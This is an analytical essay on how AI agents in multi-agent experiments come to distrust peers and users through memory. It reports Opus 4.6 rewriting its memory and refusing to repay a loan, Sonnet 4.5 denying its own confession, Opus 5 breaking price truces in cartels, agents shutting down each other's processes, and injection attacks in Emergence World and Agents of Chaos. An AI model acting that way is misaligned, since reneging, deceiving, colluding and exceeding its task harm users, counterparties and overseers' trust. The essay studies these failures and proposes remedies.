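| 3:16 pm | GLM-5.2 files a direct message from the same user as instance 58 of Pattern 14 |
| 3:24 pm | GLM-5.2 warns the group of a coordinated pressure campaign by three parties |
| 3:57 pm | Opus 4.6 edits its memory file, replacing the instruction "IGNORE ALL SPAM" with "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign" |
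| 7 August, 9:42 am | Opus 4.5 doubts that it wrote some of its own earlier messages |
| 12:07 pm | Opus 4.6 declares that it will not repay the loan, even if a user gives it the full amount |

The suspicion had some basis. The break-in was real, and floomf2653 considers some of the later messages malicious, though the intruder was apparently a "white hat", someone who breaks in without malicious intent. But it is normal for a lender to want its money the day before a loan is due. Opus 4.6 had also invited the user to email it directly. When the user wrote to it directly through the site's own message system, GLM-5.2 treated the change of channel as a new tactic.

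The agents had similar trouble with gifts. Manifold charges 10 mana to send a message, so dozens of users who told Opus 4.6 to repay the loan also sent it a little mana. One user sent 5,000 mana and asked Opus 4.6 to use it for the repayment. According to floomf2653, the agents first classified these payments as pressure. Later, three agents drafted a post that described them as a community restoring what the intruder had taken.

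The last entry on the list that floomf2653 discusses, instance 66, records an impersonation that never happened. The mistake came from a gap in Opus 4.5's memory. On 6 August, Opus 4.5 passed the request for all of Opus 4.6's mana on to another user. It then told two other people that Opus 4.6 had refused, but forgot to tell this user. The next morning, its conversation with the user contained only the request, which contradicted the group's story that its members were resisting a pressure campaign. Opus 4.5 wondered whether somebody had hacked it, and GLM-5.2 accepted that explanation.

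### Whether the label caused the refusal

Floomf2653 argues that the break-in, GLM-5.2's warning and the change in memory led directly to Opus 4.6's decision not to repay. The recordings show the order of events, but the causal claim is one observer's inference, and Opus 4.6 also had a financial reason to refuse.

Opus 4.6's final refusal supports the financial explanation. It said that paying "would gut my balance and directly contradict my goal", and didn't mention manipulation in that sentence. According to the agents, gifts had brought its balance to over 5,800 mana, and the repayment was 5,150. It had enough to pay, but would have lost almost nine tenths of its balance. An agent trying to make money might refuse this without distrusting anyone.

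However, Opus 4.6 had the same goal on the morning of 6 August, when it was considering selling at a loss to repay the loan. Something changed during the next day. The label may have made a broken promise look like resistance to coercion, but the break-in also changed the agent's finances and gave it a good reason for caution. The refusal at 2:24 pm doesn't settle the matter. The warning about a campaign can't have caused it, because the warning came an hour later. But the agent was refusing a relayed request for all its money, half an hour after a break-in, which isn't the same as refusing to repay a loan. It also sent 100 mana towards the debt that afternoon.

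Both explanations could be partly right, with the money as the motive and the label as the justification. A swap test could help separate them. An experimenter would rebuild the prompt from noon on 7 August, restore the line about spam and run the decision many times. A second set of runs would keep the new line but change the goal so that the balance no longer mattered. If repayment became more common only in the second set, the memory line would have had little to do with the refusal. Some runs would also need to omit GLM-5.2's warning, because it could have the same effect as the memory line.

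The dispute is indirect evidence about distrust between agents, since most of the suspects were human users. It does show how one agent's interpretation can enter other agents' notes.

### How a suspicion hardens

In both Village cases, the agents were already suspicious when they interpreted ambiguous evidence. A hypothetical calculation shows how quickly suspicion can grow when an agent misreads such evidence. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a group of users is trying to manipulate it, and the users then send eight requests for repayment. If honest users would be just as likely to send these requests, the agent's estimate should stay at 10%. If the agent instead assumes that manipulators are twice as likely as honest users to send each request, and treats the eight requests as independent, its estimate rises to 97%.

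A list like Pattern 14 encourages this mistake because it records suspected attacks but not requests that turned out to be harmless, and its count can only rise. An agent that reads "instance 58" may take it as evidence that attacks are common, although the number depends on how readily the agents added earlier entries.

The next step happens when an agent condenses its notes. Kozobarich observed that within a session, agents often noticed when something didn't match what they thought they had done, and checked their action logs. After several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion remained, without the doubts about it. Opus 4.6's new memory line, for example, didn't distinguish the lender from the intruder or include any condition for listening again. It was also a rule for action, which is the hardest form of stored belief to correct.

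In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tested a related process with writing habits instead of judgements about peers. One agent wrote four answers to each open-ended question, and the program stored the answer that an evaluator scored highest. The evaluator was biased towards either longer answers or phrases that suggest authority, such as "studies show". A second agent then worked with these stored answers in its memory, and Liu measured how far its behaviour differed from that of an agent whose memory held answers chosen by an unbiased evaluator.

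The preference for length reached the second agent in one DeepSeek model, with a measured difference of 13.18 when the store kept whole answers and 2.03 when it kept summaries written by a language model. The difference was zero in a newer DeepSeek model and in a single run with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The preference for authority phrases had no effect in any of 15 controlled runs. The paper's abstract also gives a figure of 11.45 for authority, but this came from one exploratory run that Liu could not replicate. Even the positive result is hard to interpret, because Liu defines the evaluator's scores as lying between 0 and 1, and on that scale the difference could never exceed 1.

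A smaller finding, that summarising raised the density of authority phrases from 3.2 to 5.1 per 100 words, may matter more for grudges. Liu suggests that these phrases are attached to the main claims, which a summariser keeps while cutting the surrounding text. A word such as "deceptive" in a note about a peer might survive for the same reason, while the details of the peer's actions are lost. This is an extrapolation, because Liu did not study notes about peers. The authority phrases did not change the second agent's behaviour in the controlled runs, so a judgement that survives summarising may still have no effect.

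Other agents can then make the conclusion look better supported than it is. Kozobarich describes how agreement among several Village agents came to feel like evidence for their shared interpretation. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports that signs of consensus were especially influential in its experiments on agents with persistent memory. It compares this to conformity in people and draws on the sleeper effect, in which a claim keeps its influence after people forget that its source was unreliable.

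*Agents of Chaos* describes a case in which two agents agreed but their agreement added no evidence. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email, chat accounts and memory files they could edit. One researcher emailed two of the agents, Doug and Mira, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, pretending to be their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and chat accounts. Both agents rightly rejected the story, but they checked it by asking the owner's chat account for confirmation, and an impostor in control of that account would have given the same answer. One agent then called the other's agreement "good redundancy", although both had relied on the same check.

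The two agents also dismissed every other proof the researcher offered. Doug pointed out that accepting such proof would let the sender decide what counted as evidence. This is a sound reason to be careful with a stranger, but following it would leave an owner who had really lost the account with no way to regain the agents' trust.

Suspicion can also become true because agents act on it. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), a news report, describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several agents access to the same computer system. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none initially knew that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing one another, the agents had concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose and had begun to fight, even shutting down each other's processes.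 The incompatible tasks were enough to explain the first conflicts. But once the agents started retaliating, the interference became deliberate, and an agent that checked its recent logs would have found plenty of evidence for its originally mistaken belief.

### Warnings that change nothing

An agent can also correctly recognise a danger and fail to act on it. In the saboteur game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally posted in the group chat that it had rolled a 1. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed immediately. Sonnet denied it, and when Opus 4.6 produced the time-stamped logs, Sonnet insisted that the others had confused its private memory with the public chat. Some agents couldn't find the message and began to doubt the evidence. Kozobarich reports that the agent that had first raised the alarm apologised for "amplifying unverified information". The group had earlier excluded GPT-5 over the spacing in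 a script, but it trusted Sonnet's written confession less after Sonnet confidently denied it.

The study *Emergence World* looked for this kind of failure on a larger scale. According to a news report by Adrien (2026), *Ces agents IA repèrent le piège… puis tombent quand même dedans*, the study ran eight small virtual worlds for 16 days. Each world had ten agents that could use tools, talk to each other and store memories. The researchers attacked the agents by hiding malicious instructions in content, planting false information and exposing other agents' private memories. None of the worlds withstood all three attacks.

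Some agents recognised dangerous content and warned their neighbours about it, but sometimes kept interacting with it themselves. Some of the malicious instructions ended up in the agents' memories. In one case, agents opened a malicious address about 46 hours after the attack. In every world with false information, some agents acted on it or published it before checking it, and could then pass it on as true.

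Adrien gives no figures for how often an agent ignored its own warning, and the cause is unclear. An agent may fail to retrieve the warning when it next meets the content, or it may retrieve the warning but give it too little weight. It may also open the content to investigate it. The warning itself could also contribute, since a note such as "do not open this address" contains the address, and a careless summary could keep the address but drop the instruction. Swapping the stored items, both in the memory store and directly in the context window, would help distinguish these causes.

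Agents sometimes heed each other's warnings. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, and Mira complied. When their owner later reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them, starting with a legitimate conversation, then asking them to list files and finally to move them. Mira replied that it had become too comfortable with small requests and would stop complying with such requests from the researcher.

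Nobody had told the agents to share their observations of the researcher, and Doug was right that she was probing them. But Mira's promise is weaker evidence of a lasting change than a later refusal would have been. In both this episode and the loan dispute, one agent told another that somebody's requests fitted a pattern of manipulation. Doug, however, described three specific acts that Mira could compare with its own experience of the same person. GLM-5.2's warning treated several people with different interests as part of one campaign, which made it much harder for the other agents to check.

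In the libel case mentioned earlier, the researchers tested whether someone could exploit this willingness to share warnings. After the two-week study had ended, one of them posed as the owner of an agent called Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5. She told it that a named person was planning to harm the owner and all Jews, and asked it to spread the news as widely as possible. Ash emailed its full mailing list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but failed because of an unrelated suspension. Within minutes, several participants in the research wrote to ask about the message. The case shows that one agent would spread an accusation without checking it, but not that other agents would believe it, because the known replies came from people.

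Telling agents to act on every warning they receive would have helped in *Emergence World*, but it would have made Ash's message more harmful. A warning needs some connection to evidence its recipient can check before it has much influence on how the recipient treats another agent.

### Broken truces between rivals

Agents have better reasons to distrust competitors than colleagues. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, several agents run vending machines at the same location for a year and try to make the most money. The agents can email, trade with and pay each other. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, they know their rivals are AI systems, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs each machine.

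In July 2026, the competitors were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of one betrayal. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, which reduced its profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64. If the three had been sharing sales equally and every customer then chose the cheapest machine, the cut would have nearly tripled Sol's profit for as long as the others kept their promise.

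TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the games, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. These figures are second-hand, and the article misreports Opus 5's average solo balance of $11,182 as a competition result. But they are consistent with Andon Labs' own later statement, in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games.

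The published results don't establish whether the agents changed their behaviour after a rival broke an agreement. Opus 5 broke eleven truces in six games, so it broke at least two in the same game. A rival may therefore have trusted it again after a betrayal, which would mean that its bad record had too little effect. But Opus 5 could also have had truces with both rivals at once and broken them at the same time.

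A rival's prices would be a poor measure of distrust, because when Sol lowers its price to $2.14, the other agents have reason to match it whether or not they remember the promise. To test whether the memory mattered, Andon Labs could make Sol return to $2.15 and propose a new floor, then compare agents whose notes still contain the broken promise with agents whose notes no longer do.

Agents could do little about a rival except compete with it. They could report misconduct to the management, but according to TechRepublic, every report got the same automatic reply and no intervention followed. An agent that stops reporting a cheating rival under these conditions may have learned that reports are useless, rather than forgotten or forgiven the cheating.

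Lasting distrust between the sellers would also have helped customers, because the truces were agreements to keep prices high. Opus 5 noted that such an agreement might violate US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. It therefore had no memories of a broken price agreement, and its games provide no evidence of how it would treat a rival that had betrayed it.

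### Remedies and where they apply

A system can check an entry before storing it. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) tests this with a filter that admits new facts based on how consistent the model's own answers are. Without the filter, half of the stored facts were wrong, and the agent's score for answering questions from memory levelled off at 0.45 out of 1. With it, the share of wrong facts fell below 3% by turn 90 of 100, and the score rose to 0.88. Under the default settings, the overall error rate was 5.9% for Qwen2.5-32B and 3.4% for Gemma 4 31B.

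This is good evidence for filtering facts, but it may not carry over to judgments about peers, because a model can be consistently wrong. If DeepSeek had judged five times whether GPT-5 was guilty, it might well have given the same answer each time. A better way to check an accusation would be to consider what an innocent peer would have done in the same situation. A creditor would still have asked for money, and badly indented code would still have produced some string of Es and Gs.

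When an agent later summarises its notes, it could link each verdict to the events behind it, who reported them and any later correction. An entry on Claude Code would then include the administrator's statement, making it harder for an agent to turn the entry into a false claim of technical problems. But storing the evidence isn't enough. Village agents can search the project's history but seldom make practical use of it, and the group remained unconvinced even when Opus 4.6 produced the logs of Sonnet's confession. A program could put the original evidence into the prompt whenever an agent is about to exclude a peer, so the agent wouldn't have to look it up.

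Liu suggests quarantining suspicious memories until somebody has verified them, and having unbiased evaluators audit the store regularly, but tested neither. Liu did test rewriting stored answers to remove the bias, which reduced the difference in the second agent's behaviour from 6.82 to 0.70 for the preference for length. Rewriting an accusation would be riskier, because a neutral version of "B stole the password" might leave out a warning that the agent needs.

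Groups could reduce false agreement by having each agent examine the evidence and record a judgement before it sees anyone else's. In the saboteur game, the other agents would have looked at GPT-5's script before hearing about the egg. If several had independently found the same pattern, their agreement would have been stronger evidence, though agents on the same model might still make the same mistake. No group tried this in the incidents described here.

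Expiry dates would help with rules that outlast their purpose. Opus 4.6 could have written that it would ignore unverified payment requests for 24 hours while it secured its account, and then contact the lender. The rule would have protected it after the break-in without giving it a permanent reason to ignore the debt. But a short expiry date can remove a sound warning. In *Emergence World*, agents opened the malicious address 46 hours after the attack, so a warning that lasted one day would have disappeared by then. It would be safer for the agent to recheck an entry when it expires than for the entry to be deleted automatically.

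Agents can make such checks by giving a distrusted peer a small task whose result they can verify. *OpenLife* (2026) describes long-running agents that took up a similar practice after two minor incidents. They began to keep a trust level for each contact in memory and to verify outcomes instead of relying on claims. There was no comparison group to show whether this made the agents safer or their judgements fairer. The practice would also have helped little in the saboteur game, where a saboteur could do a day of good work to hide one egg.

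The most direct remedy for warnings that agents store and ignore is to have the program enforce them, rather than leave the final decision to the model. If an agent flags an address as malicious, the program could refuse to open that address for any agent until someone has reviewed it. False accusations would then do more harm, so blocking suits addresses and files better than other agents. *Emergence World* proposes a related measure, stricter separation of the agents' memories and tools, and also recommends longer safety tests. According to Adrien's report, these are proposals for future work, so it is not yet known how much they would help.
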